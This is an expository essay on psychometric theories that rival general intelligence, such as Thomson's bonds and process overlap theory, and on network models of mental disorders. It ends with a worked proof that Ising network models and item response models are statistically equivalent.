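This is the one-factor formula again, with √p as the loading. It also gives Spearman's hierarchy, since a test that uses 80% of the bonds should correlate twice as strongly with any third test as one that uses 20%. The fit improves as the number of bonds grows. Random variation in which bonds each test samples typically shifts a correlation of 0.5 by about 0.05 with 100 bonds, but by only about 0.005 with 10,000.

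Tredoux objects that the model contains general intelligence under another name. On this view, each bond is a small piece of general ability because it can help with any test, and the whole pool is "a conjectured reservoir of general intelligence sliced and diced into pieces". The objection is mathematically fair, since a person's total over all the bonds correlates at √p with each test, just as g would. But this total, like the sum of limits in the mutualism model, need not correspond to any single property of the person. Tredoux also complains that Thomson never explained how a task activates the right bonds, and this is harder to answer.

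### The case against bonds

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, both defenders of g, raised three objections, which van der Maas and colleagues listed in 2006 as reasons why few researchers had accepted Thomson's theory:

- Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should use few bonds.
- Some tests that seem unrelated, such as scanning a display and scanning one's memory, correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly.
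- Brain damage can destroy one ability and spare others. If each test's bonds were a random sample from the whole brain, damage should lower all scores together.

Eysenck (1987), in *Thomson's "Bonds" or Spearman's "Energy"*, supports the point about narrow tests with a reanalysis of aircrew selection tests. A reaction-time test in which people discriminated between signals had an average g loading of 0.58, higher than those of reading comprehension and arithmetic reasoning. By Thomson's formula, a loading of 0.58 means that the test uses 0.58², or about a third, of all the bonds in the mind. Eysenck found this absurd for such a simple task and regarded the result as fairly decisive.

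The argument assumes that a task that looks simple uses few bonds. Thomson's theory has no independent way of counting bonds, so a supporter could reply that reacting quickly to signals takes more of the mind than it appears to. That reply would defend the theory only by making it hard to test, and Eysenck quotes an earlier critic who said that no evidence bears on the theory. In 2017 van der Maas and colleagues also doubted that the facts behind the objections were robust. They noted that a test of strictly one ability seems impossible to construct, which makes some overlap between tests inevitable.

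David Bartholomew, who had conceded that something other than g might produce the correlations, later helped to revive this alternative. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) offered a modern version, generalized to allow several factors. A 2013 follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, says this version can compete with Spearman's model on equal terms, both biologically and statistically. It also says that no statistical test can tell the two models apart, although they give radically different pictures of how the brain works. This refutes the claim that factor analysis favours g, but equal fit does not explain why a reaction-time test should need a third of the mind.

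### Executive processes as bottlenecks

In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) keep the overlap but drop the idea that the shared elements are interchangeable. They distinguish domain-specific processes, such as those for handling words or shapes, from executive processes, which are used to keep a goal in mind, switch between rules and suppress tempting mistakes. In one of their examples, people must choose the next number after 2, 4 and 8 from the options 9, 12, 14 and 20. Most people think of 16 at once and have to suppress it before they can find the rule that gives 14 (the differences grow by two). Although the item is numerical, much of its difficulty lies in that suppression, which puzzles and verbal analogies probably require too.

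Answering any kind of item requires some executive processes, so all tests correlate with each other. Verbal items also share verbal processes, mainly with one another, and this kind of overlap makes correlations stronger within each domain.

The theory also departs from Thomson in how the processes combine. His bonds add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway allow this within a domain but not between domains. For an item that a person gets either right or wrong, their formula is

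P(correct) = Πₗ exp(Sₗ) / (1 + exp(Sₗ)), where Sₗ = Σₘ aₗ(θₗₘ − bₗ)

Here l runs over the domains the item involves and m over the processes within a domain. The person's level on a process is θ, the difficulty of a domain's part of the item is b, and a determines how sharply that part separates strong from weak performers. Each fraction is the chance of getting past one domain's part, and Π means these chances are multiplied together.

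Suppose an item draws on one executive and one verbal process, with a = 1 and b = 0 for both. Someone with an executive level of −1 and a verbal level of 3 has a 27% chance of passing the executive part and a 95% chance of passing the verbal part, so they answer correctly 26% of the time. Someone with a level of 1 on both answers correctly 53% of the time. In process overlap theory, no amount of verbal skill can raise the first person's chance above 27%, an effect Kovacs and Conway call a bottleneck. If levels added up across domains instead, both people would have a total of 2 and an 88% chance of success.

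Their best illustration comes from experiments by the neuroscientist John Duncan. People watched two streams of letters and digits and read out the letters from one side only. Near the end of each trial, a sign indicated whether they should stay on that side or switch. Almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a test of fluid intelligence failed to follow the sign, while people who scored above average hardly ever failed. Those who failed could still repeat the instruction afterwards, and they performed normally when given feedback after each trial, so they had understood the task but lost track of the goal while doing it.

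The bottleneck could explain why several studies have found weaker correlations between tests in more able groups. In the formula, an increase in executive level from −2 to −1 more than doubles the chance of passing the executive part of an item (from 12% to 27%), and so more than doubles the chance of success on every item with such a part, verbal or spatial. An increase from 2 to 3 raises that chance by only 8% in relative terms (from 88% to 95%). Executive differences therefore dominate scores in a low-scoring group, while specific abilities matter more in a high-scoring group. Evidence for this pattern is mixed, as the previous section described for children of different ages, so the pattern supports the theory only to the extent that it is real.

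Kovacs and Conway also use the distinction to answer Jensen and Eysenck. In their account, a test's g loading depends on how much it taxes executive processes, even if it uses few processes in total. Repeating digits backwards requires executive control, while repeating them forwards mostly requires storage, so the two need not correlate strongly. The effect of brain damage should also depend on where it occurs. In one study of patients, damage to certain frontal and parietal regions was associated with a loss of 6.5 fluid IQ points, compared with one point for the same amount of damage elsewhere.

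The reply is weakest on the scanning tasks. Kovacs and Conway say that these correlate because both are good measures of executive processes, which is plausible but close to inferring the cause from the correlation. They have independent support on reaction times. In a 1990 study, people's slowest responses correlated with g almost twice as strongly as their fastest ones. Occasional lapses of attention would produce this result and would also explain how a simple task can have a high loading on g.

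The theory also has to explain why fluid reasoning correlates almost perfectly with g, which looks like evidence that reasoning ability is the common cause. Kovacs and Conway argue instead that the specific abilities largely cancel out in a varied battery, leaving mostly executive differences, and that fluid reasoning tests measure these with little else mixed in. They add that fluid reasoning and g are not interchangeable, because working memory capacity correlates at 0.72 to 0.85 with fluid reasoning but at only 0.48 with g. However, these figures come from different meta-analyses and may not be strictly comparable.

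In this theory, g is an index, like socioeconomic status, but narrower abilities such as verbal ability are real causes of test scores. Kovacs and Conway also used their formula to simulate test scores without any general ability, and found that a model with g at the top of a hierarchy fitted the data.

The theory would lose much of its point if all executive processes turned out to be one process, because that process would affect performance on nearly every test and could reasonably be called general intelligence. Kovacs and Conway cite low correlations between different executive tests as evidence of several processes. But an influential 2000 study that separated three of them (shifting between tasks, updating memory and inhibiting responses) found that they were correlated, and later studies have not always found the same three.

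### Facts and procedures that wire together

*The Wiring of Intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and colleagues, 2019) models each person's mind as a network that grows as the person learns. The network's nodes are single facts and procedures, which are much smaller units than abilities.

*Evolving networks of human intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and van der Maas, 2021), a later paper by the same group, explains the steps with an example from arithmetic. When a child first meets an addition problem, a new node appears. The node is either mastered or not mastered, which an observer can see only when the child tries the problem. If the child memorizes the answer, the node stays unconnected to other additions, but if the child works it out with a procedure, the node becomes linked to the other problems the child solves that way.

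Links can join only nodes in the same state. A correct procedure therefore creates a group of mastered problems, and a systematic mistake, such as always forgetting to carry, can create a group of unmastered ones. As the child learns, a node may change state and no longer match its neighbours. The theory assumes that rewiring eventually removes such conflicts.

Savi and colleagues formalize this with the Fortuin–Kasteleyn model from statistical physics, which assigns probabilities to both the links and the states of the nodes. Suppose two nodes are connected, directly or through other nodes, in 20% of people. In those people, the nodes always have the same state. In the other 80%, assume for simplicity that each node is independently mastered or not with equal probability, so the states match by chance in half of these people. The nodes therefore match in 20% + 40% = 60% of people, which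 gives a correlation of 0.2. Correlations cannot be negative, because no link forces two nodes into opposite states.

Small correlations between nodes add up to larger correlations between tests. If two tests cover 20 nodes each, and any two nodes correlate at 0.10 within a test and at 0.05 between the tests, the total scores correlate at 0.34. If links are more common within a domain than between domains, the tests also form groups, as they do in real test batteries. But the positive manifold depends on the rule that only nodes in the same state can connect. Savi and colleagues assume this rule, much as mutualism assumes that abilities mostly help one another.

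The model allows people to have different links. One child may connect a set of sums through counting, another may connect them through a rule about tens, and a third may have memorized them separately. Two people with equal scores can therefore have different networks, and the difference may be partly due to luck. Savi and colleagues illustrate this with Pólya's urn, which in its classic version starts with one white and one black marble. Someone repeatedly draws a marble at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After ten draws, every number of white draws from none to ten is equally likely, even though the rules and the starting point are always the same. Early successes in learning might make later ones more likely, just as drawing a white marble makes another white draw more likely.

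The model reproduces the positive manifold, the hierarchy of factors and the Matthew effect, a widening gap between strong and weak learners. The hierarchy is well established in real people, but the Matthew effect is less certain. Some studies find that gaps close instead, and the 2021 paper describes the evidence for either pattern as ambiguous. Its illustration of the effect also compares separate simulated people with networks of different sizes, instead of following one group as its networks grow.

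That choice reflects a limitation of the model. The theory is about growth, but its mathematics describes a finished network. If nodes and links appear over time, the network may no longer follow the Fortuin–Kasteleyn probabilities, in which case the model no longer guarantees positive correlations. Savi and colleagues proposed three ways around this in 2019 but say that each has limitations.

The 2021 paper is mainly a programme for future work and does not solve the problem. It calls for data that follow learners closely enough to establish how abilities develop, and for models that include what psychologists already know about learning, such as the effects of practice tests, spacing, feedback and forgetting. It also calls the mutualism model static because the model describes a cognitive system in equilibrium. The criticism seems a little harsh because the model is built on a growth equation,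 but its links do stay fixed while the abilities grow.

### What researchers would have to find

All these theories imply positive correlations between tests, so the evidence that separates them has to concern how minds work. Thomson's theory requires many small, independent elements that recur in tests with no obvious similarity. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that the correlations would disappear if researchers could build tests that each measured only one intended ability. Kovacs and Conway also infer from Thomson's account that a test's g loading should increase with the number of active brain areas, wherever they are.

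If process overlap theory is right, a test's loading on the general factor should depend on particular brain areas, mainly in the prefrontal cortex. Researchers would also have to find several distinct executive processes whose failures cause errors in many kinds of tests. The theory would gain further support if verbal and spatial working memory correlated more strongly among people with below-average scores, and if reminders that relieve people of keeping a goal in mind weakened a test's correlation with other tests.

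Scores on whole tests are too coarse to evaluate the growing-network theory. Supporting it would require records of individual learners in which linked facts and procedures change state together. For example, a child who comes to understand carrying should soon get a whole set of sums right. The facts and procedures that change together should also differ between children who have the same total score but learned in different ways.

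Mutualism requires evidence that a higher level of one ability makes another grow more. Kovacs and Conway doubt that this happens across distant domains, where learning seems to transfer poorly. They also argue that mutualism predicts correlations between very simple cognitive tasks in adults, whereas studies have found that such tasks each correlate with g but not with one another. They find mutualism much more plausible within a domain, where one skill more easily helps another. Mutualism could then explain why verbal abilities form a group, and shared executive processes could explain why that group correlates with spatial ability.

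## Mental disorders as networks of symptoms that cause one another

Van der Maas also helped extend mutualism from abilities to mental disorders. In *Comorbidity*, Cramer, Waldorp and colleagues (2010) argue that symptoms of depression occur together because they cause one another. A person who sleeps badly becomes tired and cannot concentrate. This leads to worry and thoughts of inferiority, which cause more sleepless nights. The mutualism model needs one change to fit such cases, because its abilities settle at one final level, whereas people become depressed and recover, sometimes more than once. Cramer and colleagues therefore suggest that a symptom network probably has at least two stable states, one healthy and one disordered.

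If the network theory is right, there is no separate depression behind the symptoms. The symptoms are parts of the disorder, whereas in the common cause model they measure it. *A Network Perspective on the Comorbidity of Personality Disorders and Mental Disorders* compares a disorder to the canine family, which consists of wolves, foxes and dogs but does not cause them. The theory allows for bodily processes between symptoms. Lack of sleep presumably causes fatigue through the processes that regulate sleep, and Cramer and colleagues count this as a direct link because one symptom really does affect the other.

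### How a disorder could sustain itself

Borsboom turned these ideas into a general theory in 2017. Its components are the symptoms in current diagnostic manuals. Some groups of symptoms affect each other more strongly than they affect other symptoms, and psychiatrists recognise these groups as disorders.

A disorder begins when something outside the network activates a symptom. After the death of a partner, for example, a person's mood drops, and insomnia, self-reproach and anxiety may follow. If the links between symptoms are weak, the symptoms fade. Borsboom gives normal grief as a possible example, since it can look exactly like major depression while it lasts. If the links are strong, the symptoms keep each other active after the original cause has gone. He calls this hysteresis, meaning that a system's present state depends on its history as well as on present conditions, and cites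 post-traumatic stress disorder, which outlasts the trauma.

Health and illness then depend on more than the number of symptoms. A grieving person with a weakly connected network is healthy by Borsboom's definition, despite having many symptoms. Someone whose medication suppresses all psychotic symptoms may still have a strongly connected network and be vulnerable.

The main argument for the theory is that psychiatry has found hardly any common causes, though this is weak evidence that none exist. Cramer and colleagues cite the hypothesis that a shortage of serotonin causes depression. Drugs that target the shortage helped only some patients, which in their view ruled it out as the common cause. But different underlying causes in different patients would also explain that result.

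Another argument for the network model is that it would explain why individual genetic variants account for so little of the variation in anxiety and depression. A network of 20 symptoms has 380 possible links, counting each direction separately, and the same few genes are unlikely to control them all. Thomson's theory of many small overlapping processes would explain the small effects equally well, though.

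### Bridge symptoms

About 45% of people who meet the criteria for one mental disorder also receive another diagnosis, which psychiatrists call comorbidity. Researchers who treat disorders as latent variables usually explain it by a correlation between the two disorders or by a common cause of both. Others suspect it is partly an artefact, because diagnostic manuals list some symptoms under several disorders.

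Sleep problems, fatigue, restlessness and poor concentration appear in the criteria for both major depression and generalized anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent, excessive worry. Cramer and colleagues call these shared symptoms bridge symptoms and think they are how one disorder leads to another. In an example from *Mental disorders as networks of problems*, a stressful event causes symptoms of depression, which activate the bridge symptoms, which then activate symptoms of anxiety. On this view, comorbidity is a normal result of how symptoms interact, and any line between the two disorders is partly conventional.

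Cramer and colleagues looked for this pattern in the National Comorbidity Survey Replication, a large American survey. Symptoms of depression were associated with symptoms of anxiety as strongly as with other symptoms of depression, and an algorithm that searched for separate clusters found none. When they removed the symptoms that the two disorders share, few strong connections between the disorders remained, and these mostly involved depressed mood and loss of interest.

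Cramer and colleagues also fitted a model in which the two disorders connect only through bridge symptoms. It did better than a model with no connections at all and better than a more complicated network. The comparison did not include a latent variable model, so it does not show whether a common cause would explain the data better. They claim only that their hypothesis is "not a priori wrong".

An earlier study of Israeli combat veterans seemed to show that overlapping symptoms matter little. When the researchers removed the symptoms shared by depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, 98% of the veterans with a lifetime diagnosis of depression still qualified for it, as did 70% of those with a lifetime diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder. Cramer and colleagues reply that the shared symptoms may already have activated the others, so removing them from the count would not undo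 their effect. This is possible, but the bridge hypothesis could then fit the data whether or not the diagnoses disappear, and only records of which symptoms came first could settle the question.

Later researchers have also used the term "bridge symptom" for symptoms that belong to only one disorder but connect it to another. For example, bodily sensations of anxiety may link anxiety to bulimia. *The Differential Role of Central and Bridge Symptoms in Deactivating Psychopathological Networks* (Castro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds by deleting symptoms from 51 published networks. Deleting connecting symptoms broke the networks into more pieces than deleting symptoms at random, but had no greater effect on the other measures. Deleting overlapping symptoms, the kind that Cramer and colleagues had in mind, had little effect. This is only weak evidence against the 2010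 proposal, because deleting a symptom from a statistical network is a poor simulation of treating it.

### A simulated depression

According to the theory, strong links between symptoms make people vulnerable. In *Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System*, Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues (2016) tested whether this follows from a realistic set of links. They used interviews with 8,973 twins from the Virginia Adult Twin Study of Psychiatric and Substance Use Disorders. The interviews covered 14 symptoms of depression lasting at least five days in the previous year, and about 11% of the twins had been depressed that year. Cramer and colleagues fitted the Ising model, a network model for variables with two states, to the yes-or-no answers and estimated a threshold for each symptom and a weight for each pair.

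They then treated these numbers as properties of a single person whose symptoms switch on and off over time. At each step, symptom i receives a total activation

Aᵢ(t) = Σⱼ cWᵢⱼXⱼ(t − 1) + S(t)

and its probability of being active is

P(Xᵢ(t) = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(bᵢ − Aᵢ(t)))

Here Xⱼ is 1 if symptom j was active at the previous step and 0 otherwise, Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between symptoms i and j, and bᵢ is the threshold of symptom i. S is stress, which affects all symptoms equally and was absent from the first simulation. The multiplier c strengthens or weakens all the links. For example, a symptom with a threshold of 3 has a 5% chance of being active when it receives no activation. If its active neighbours contribute 3, the chance rises to 50%, and if c doubles that contribution, the chance rises to 95%.

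Cramer and colleagues ran the model for 10,000 steps with c at 0.8 (weak), 1.1 (medium) and 2.0 (strong), starting each time without symptoms. In the published plots, which cover the first 1,500 steps, the weak network never had more than seven active symptoms. At one point it went from seven to none without any change in its settings, which Cramer and colleagues compare to spontaneous recovery. The medium network developed more symptoms but soon returned to a healthier state. The strong network quickly became depressed and stayed that way, without any outside influence. Cramer and colleagues suggest that strong links might explain depressions that seem to start without a trigger, but they call this finding exploratory.

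The simulation is less realistic than its use of real data suggests. The weights describe differences between people, and Cramer and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether such results apply within one person. Each pair of symptoms has only one weight, so fatigue and insomnia affect each other equally. The links in the strong network are twice as strong as the estimated ones, and this doubling was not based on patient data. That network also sometimes reaches the maximum of 14 symptoms, which is impossible for a patient because the list includes both weight loss and weight gain.

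### Why removing the stress may not be enough

A simpler model, which is an illustration constructed here and not part of the 2016 paper, shows how strong links produce hysteresis. Suppose that all symptoms affect each other equally and let m be the share that is active. In a steady state,

m = logistic(−b + Wm), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

W is the total strength of the links between symptoms, and b is the threshold, which stress lowers. The share of symptoms that are active has to produce just enough activation to maintain itself.

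With W = 6 and b = 3, this happens at three values. If 7% of the symptoms are active, they contribute 0.42, and logistic(−3 + 0.42) is again 0.07. If 93% are active, they contribute 5.58, and logistic(−3 + 5.58) is 0.93. Both states are stable. The third value, 50%, is unstable, because activity slightly above it rises to 93% and activity slightly below it falls to 7%.

The table follows a person with strong links and a person with weak links through the same events.

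| Event | b | Active share with W = 6 | Active share with W = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stress | 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Stress | 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| The stress ends | 3.0 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Conditions become better than before | 3.3 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Conditions improve further | 3.5 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Conditions return to the starting point | 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

With strong links, the healthy state disappears once b falls below about 2.58, and the disordered state disappears only when b rises above about 3.42. Between these values, both states are possible and the person's history determines which one occurs, so a disorder brought on by stress can persist after the stress ends.

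With W = 3, the network has only one stable state at any given level of stress. A small increase in active symptoms produces at most three quarters as much further activity, so any disturbance dies out. Two stable states require W to be above 4. Severe stress can still cause many symptoms, with 94% active at b = 0, but the active share falls along the same path as the stress recedes.

The 14-symptom model behaved similarly when Cramer and colleagues varied the stress gradually between −15 and 15. In the weak network, the number of symptoms rose and fell smoothly. The strong network jumped from no symptoms to 14 at a stress of about 2 and returned to none only when the stress fell to about −4. Zero represents no outside influence, so ending the stress would not have been enough to clear the symptoms, and something would have had to actively suppress them. Zero also lies between the two jumps,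 which would explain why chance alone could tip the strong network into depression in the first simulation.

The medium and strong networks skipped over states with roughly two to nine symptoms. Depression could then be a distinct condition in people with strong links between symptoms and a matter of degree in people with weak ones, so the old dispute over which it is might have no single answer. The model also slowed down before each jump, which might serve as an early-warning signal.

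Hysteresis still appeared when the researchers varied the weights, the thresholds and the number of symptoms, and it increased with connectivity. The theory is therefore coherent and does not depend on particular parameter values. But the model assumes that symptoms activate each other, so its behaviour can't show that they do in patients.

### Recovery and relapse

Borsboom distinguishes three kinds of treatment: those that act on symptoms, those that remove outside triggers and those that weaken the links between symptoms. Cognitive behavioural therapy might weaken the link between delusions and social withdrawal by teaching a person to live with a delusion without withdrawing from other people.

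In the illustration with W = 6 and b = 3, a brief treatment only has to push the active share below 50%, after which the symptoms subside on their own. *A Dynamical Systems View of Psychiatric Disorders* (2024) notes that short interventions have had lasting effects of this kind in ecosystem restoration. Weakening the links also works, because at b = 3 the disordered state disappears when W falls below about 5.46.

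The two approaches differ in how well they protect against relapse. If W stays at 6, the next stressful event that lowers b to 2.5 causes another episode. If treatment has reduced W to 3, the same event raises the active share to only 10%. Cramer and colleagues' 2016 simulations did not cover relapse after treatment, but Borsboom draws the same conclusion from the theory. He suggests that a strongly connected network without symptoms may be in remission, and expects that successful treatment will usually have to change both the symptoms and the links.

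### Causal links and common sense

The network account depends on symptoms causing one another. Borsboom argues that many of these links are ordinary, as when people who do not sleep get tired. He adds that clinicians readily draw causal diagrams of symptoms and that some diagnoses require a causal link. A diagnosis of obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, requires that obsessions drive the compulsions. In *An agenda for symptom-based research*, a commentary on the 2010 paper, Fleeson, Furr and Arnold (2010) replied that researchers still needed to find evidence for the causal power of symptoms.

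*The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* points out that Borsboom's definition of a causal link, which relies on interventions, is hard to apply to symptoms. A peer support group, for example, may encourage someone to take their medication, but the company may also improve their mood directly. Feedback makes the definition even harder to apply, because the second symptom soon changes the first.

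A supporter can fairly reply that it would be unreasonable to doubt some causal links, such as sleeplessness causing fatigue, even if nobody can perform the ideal experiment. But we cannot judge by common sense how strong these links are, and strength matters in the illustration, where a reaction passes when W = 3 but becomes a lasting disorder when W = 6.

### Environment and biology

The theory's components are symptoms, so brains, genes and living conditions have to enter the theory in some other way. Borsboom allows them to be part of a symptom, part of the mechanism that connects two symptoms, or an influence from outside the network. Inflammation counts as outside the network even though it occurs in the body.

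Jones, Heeren and McNally (2017), in a commentary on Borsboom's paper, object that some causes do not fit any of these roles. People with panic disorder tend to misinterpret bodily sensations as signs of catastrophe, so that a racing heart makes them fear they are dying. A panic attack can then strengthen this habit. The manual does not list the misinterpretation as a symptom, but it affects symptoms and they affect it. Jones, Heeren and McNally would add such factors to the network if there is evidence that they play a causal role of their own. The same reasoning applies to the environment. Poor concentration can lead to someone losing their job, which is a new source of stress.

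Adding environmental factors makes the theory more realistic but also less definite. Its supporters have described the roulette table as part of the mechanism that links gambling to debt. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* asks why gambling laws and social norms should not then also be part of the disorder. It proposes networks with separate but connected layers for symptoms and environmental factors, though researchers would still have to decide where the disorder ends.

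Johnson and Penke (2010) raise a more basic concern, that a network alone cannot explain where a disorder comes from. Cramer and colleagues partly concede this in the 2016 paper, saying that nobody knows for certain what the links consist of, but they reply that their model reproduced known features of depression without this knowledge. This reasonably defends the model as a description of how depression persists, but it does not explain why some people have stronger links than others.

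### Symptoms that restate one another

Depressed mood and loss of pleasure are separate criteria for depression, but they may partly describe the same experience. If so, their correlation needs no causal explanation, and no treatment could change one without changing the other. In simulations, the connection between two questions about the same experience receives a large weight, so the model treats them as two symptoms that keep each other active.

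Cramer and colleagues suggested in 2010 that researchers could merge symptoms that overlap completely, such as the sleep problems listed under both depression and anxiety. Partial overlap is harder, because researchers must judge where one experience stops and another begins. Borsboom accepts that equating the network's components with the symptoms in diagnostic manuals may be an idealization, but defends it as a simple starting point that researchers can revise.

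A related difficulty is that people with the same diagnosis can have very different symptoms. In an example from the 2010 paper, Pete and Anne both have depressed mood. Pete also has poor sleep, fatigue, poor concentration and psychomotor problems, while Anne has loss of interest, self-reproach, weight problems and thoughts of suicide. If a disorder consists of its symptoms, it is unclear why Pete and Anne have the same disorder. Cramer and colleagues can answer that different parts of one larger network are active in each of them, but this works only if the network is similar in both people, and they expect the strength of the links between symptoms to vary from person to person.

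### Disorders with a common cause

Some illnesses clearly have a common cause. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2016) contrasts influenza with the network account of depression. The influenza virus causes both fever and cough, and bringing down the fever does not cure the cough. Cramer and colleagues mention Down's syndrome, whose single defining feature is all or part of an extra chromosome 21.

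Borsboom does not claim that such cases are networks, and he also limits what the theory covers within psychiatry. He thinks it fits conditions with episodes or a fairly clear onset, such as major depression, phobias and eating disorders. He is less sure that it can explain autism or personality disorders, which develop slowly. A child who avoids eye contact may miss chances to learn how relationships work, but that process takes years, while the feedback in the simulations is fast.

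The theory can also include some common causes. If inflammation makes a person tired, sad and anxious, these symptoms will be correlated because of a cause outside the network. *Extending the network perspective on comorbidity* (2010) recommends adding such latent causes explicitly. Cramer and colleagues had already allowed for hidden factors that affect some of the symptoms, and rejected only a single factor that accounts for all the correlations. Their position is sensible, but it reduces the disagreement to how much of the correlation comes from shared causes and how much from the symptoms' effects on each other.

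A common cause can also trigger symptoms that then sustain one another. *A Network Perspective on Neuropsychiatric and Cognitive Symptoms of the Post-COVID Syndrome* suggests that this may help explain why some patients still have psychiatric and cognitive symptoms after a mild infection. It adds that lingering virus or an autoimmune reaction may also contribute. Symptoms that outlast their apparent trigger therefore do not by themselves establish hysteresis, because a hidden cause may have persisted too.

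## Why a network and a latent variable can fit the same data

Cramer and colleagues used the Ising model to describe twins' reports of depression without any latent variable. Many psychologists instead use item response models to explain every answer of this kind by a latent trait, such as a person's tendency to become depressed. In *Network Psychometrics*, Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016) proved that every Ising model has a matching item response model that gives each possible pattern of answers exactly the same probability. Because of this statistical equivalence, no sample of such answers, however large, can distinguish the two models.

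### Two models of yes-or-no answers

The Ising model comes from physics. Wilhelm Lenz proposed it in 1920, and his student Ernst Ising studied it as a model of magnetism. Each particle in a piece of iron points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours, and if enough of them line up, the iron becomes a magnet. In psychology, the particles become items, such as symptoms or exam questions. Let xᵢ be 1 if item i is present or correct and −1 if it is not. The probability of a whole pattern of answers x is

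P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ τᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- τᵢ is the threshold of item i. A positive value makes the item tend towards 1, a negative value towards −1.
- ωᵢⱼ is the link between items i and j. With a positive link the two tend to be in the same state, with a negative link in opposite states, and zero means that they have no link.
- Z is the sum of the exponential over all possible patterns, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

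If all the other answers are known, the probability that item i is 1 is

P(xᵢ = 1 | other items) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(τᵢ + Σⱼ ωᵢⱼxⱼ)))

This is a logistic regression of one item on the others. The simulated symptoms in the previous section followed a similar rule, with 0 instead of −1 for an absent symptom.

In an item response model, the answers depend on latent traits instead of on one another:

P(xᵢ = 1 | t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(Σᵣ aᵢᵣtᵣ − δᵢ)))

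Here tᵣ is a person's level on trait r, δᵢ is the difficulty of item i, and aᵢᵣ is its discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates people with high and low levels of the trait. If there is only one trait and all items have the same discrimination, this is the Rasch model, a standard model in educational testing. Once the traits are known, the items are independent of one another. To get the probability of a pattern for a person with unknown traits, one averages over the distribution f(t) of traits in the population:

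P(x) = ∫ f(t) Πᵢ P(xᵢ | t) dt

### From links to traits

The exponent in the Ising model contains products of items, while the item response model has no such products. The proof removes them in three steps. The psychologist Peter Molenaar had noted the similarity between the two models in 2003, and the mathematician Mark Kac had used the proof's central trick in work on magnets in the 1960s.

**Turn the links into squares.** Put the links into a symmetric matrix Ω. The diagonal of Ω would hold each item's link with itself, but xᵢ² is always 1, so a diagonal entry adds the same constant to every pattern and Z cancels it. The diagonal is therefore a free choice. Raising all its entries by the same amount raises every eigenvalue of Ω by that amount, so one can always make sure that no eigenvalue is negative. Let λᵣ be the eigenvalues and qᵢᵣ the weight of item i in the corresponding eigenvector.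 Then, apart from a constant,

Σᵢ<ⱼ ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ = Σᵣ (λᵣ/2)(Σᵢ qᵢᵣxᵢ)²

**Replace each square by an integral.** For any number y,

exp(y²) = (1/√π) ∫ exp(2yt − t²) dt

The identity holds because 2yt − t² equals y² − (t − y)², and the area under the bell curve exp(−(t − y)²) is √π for any y. For each eigenvalue λᵣ, y is the weighted sum of answers √(λᵣ/2) Σᵢ qᵢᵣxᵢ. The left side of the identity squares this sum, which multiplies the items by one another, while the right side contains it only in the term 2yt, where the items are added.

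**Separate the items.** The exponential of a sum is a product, so each item now gets its own factor:

P(x) ∝ ∫ exp(−Σᵣ tᵣ²) Πᵢ exp(xᵢ(τᵢ + Σᵣ aᵢᵣtᵣ)) dt, where aᵢᵣ = √(2λᵣ) qᵢᵣ

Dividing each factor by its sum over the two possible answers gives exactly the item response formula, with difficulty δᵢ = −τᵢ. Multiplying by the same sums keeps the total unchanged. The product of these sums and exp(−Σᵣ tᵣ²) is the distribution f(t), up to a constant. The variable t, introduced as an aid to integration, can now be read as a latent trait on which all the answers depend.

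Each eigenvalue above zero gives one trait. An eigenvalue of zero gives discriminations of zero, so its trait affects nothing and drops out. One can also go from the traits back to the links:

ωᵢⱼ = ½ Σᵣ aᵢᵣaⱼᵣ

If every pair of items has the same link ω, for example, a single trait with a discrimination of √(2ω) on every item reproduces the whole network. *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues, 2018) discusses this case in detail. Physicists call the equal-link network the Curie–Weiss model, and in psychology it is a Rasch model.

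### Three items in a chain

Epskamp and colleagues work through a network of three items in which item 2 is linked to items 1 and 3. Both links are 0.5, and all three thresholds are −0.1. For the pattern −1, 1, −1, the thresholds contribute 0.1 to the exponent and the links contribute −1, so the exponential is exp(−0.9) = 0.407. (The chapter's text gives 0.332 here, but its table has the correct value.) The exponentials for all eight patterns add up to Z = 10.443, and dividing each one by Z gives the probability of that pattern.

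| Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 3.669 | 0.351 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.105 | 0.106 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.407 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.905 | 0.087 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.105 | 0.106 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.032 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.905 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.014 | 0.193 |

Items 1 and 3 have no direct link, but these probabilities give them a correlation of 0.21 because both tend to match item 2. Among people who give the same answer to item 2, items 1 and 3 are independent. Whatever item 3 is, item 1 has a 69% probability of being 1 if item 2 is 1, and a 23% probability if item 2 is −1.

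With zeros on the diagonal, the matrix of links has the eigenvalues 0.707, 0 and −0.707. Adding 0.707 to each diagonal entry changes them to 1.414, 0.707 and 0, so the network becomes two traits:

- The discriminations of one trait are 0.841, 1.189 and 0.841. It raises all three items together.
- The discriminations of the other are 0.841, 0 and −0.841. It raises item 1 while lowering item 3.

By the link formula, the general trait alone would give items 1 and 3 a link of ½ × 0.841 × 0.841, or about 0.35. The second trait, a contrast between the two items, contributes −0.35 and cancels that link exactly. The model needs this second trait because a single trait could leave items 1 and 3 unlinked only if one of them had zero discrimination, and that item would then have no link with item 2 either, which would break the chain.

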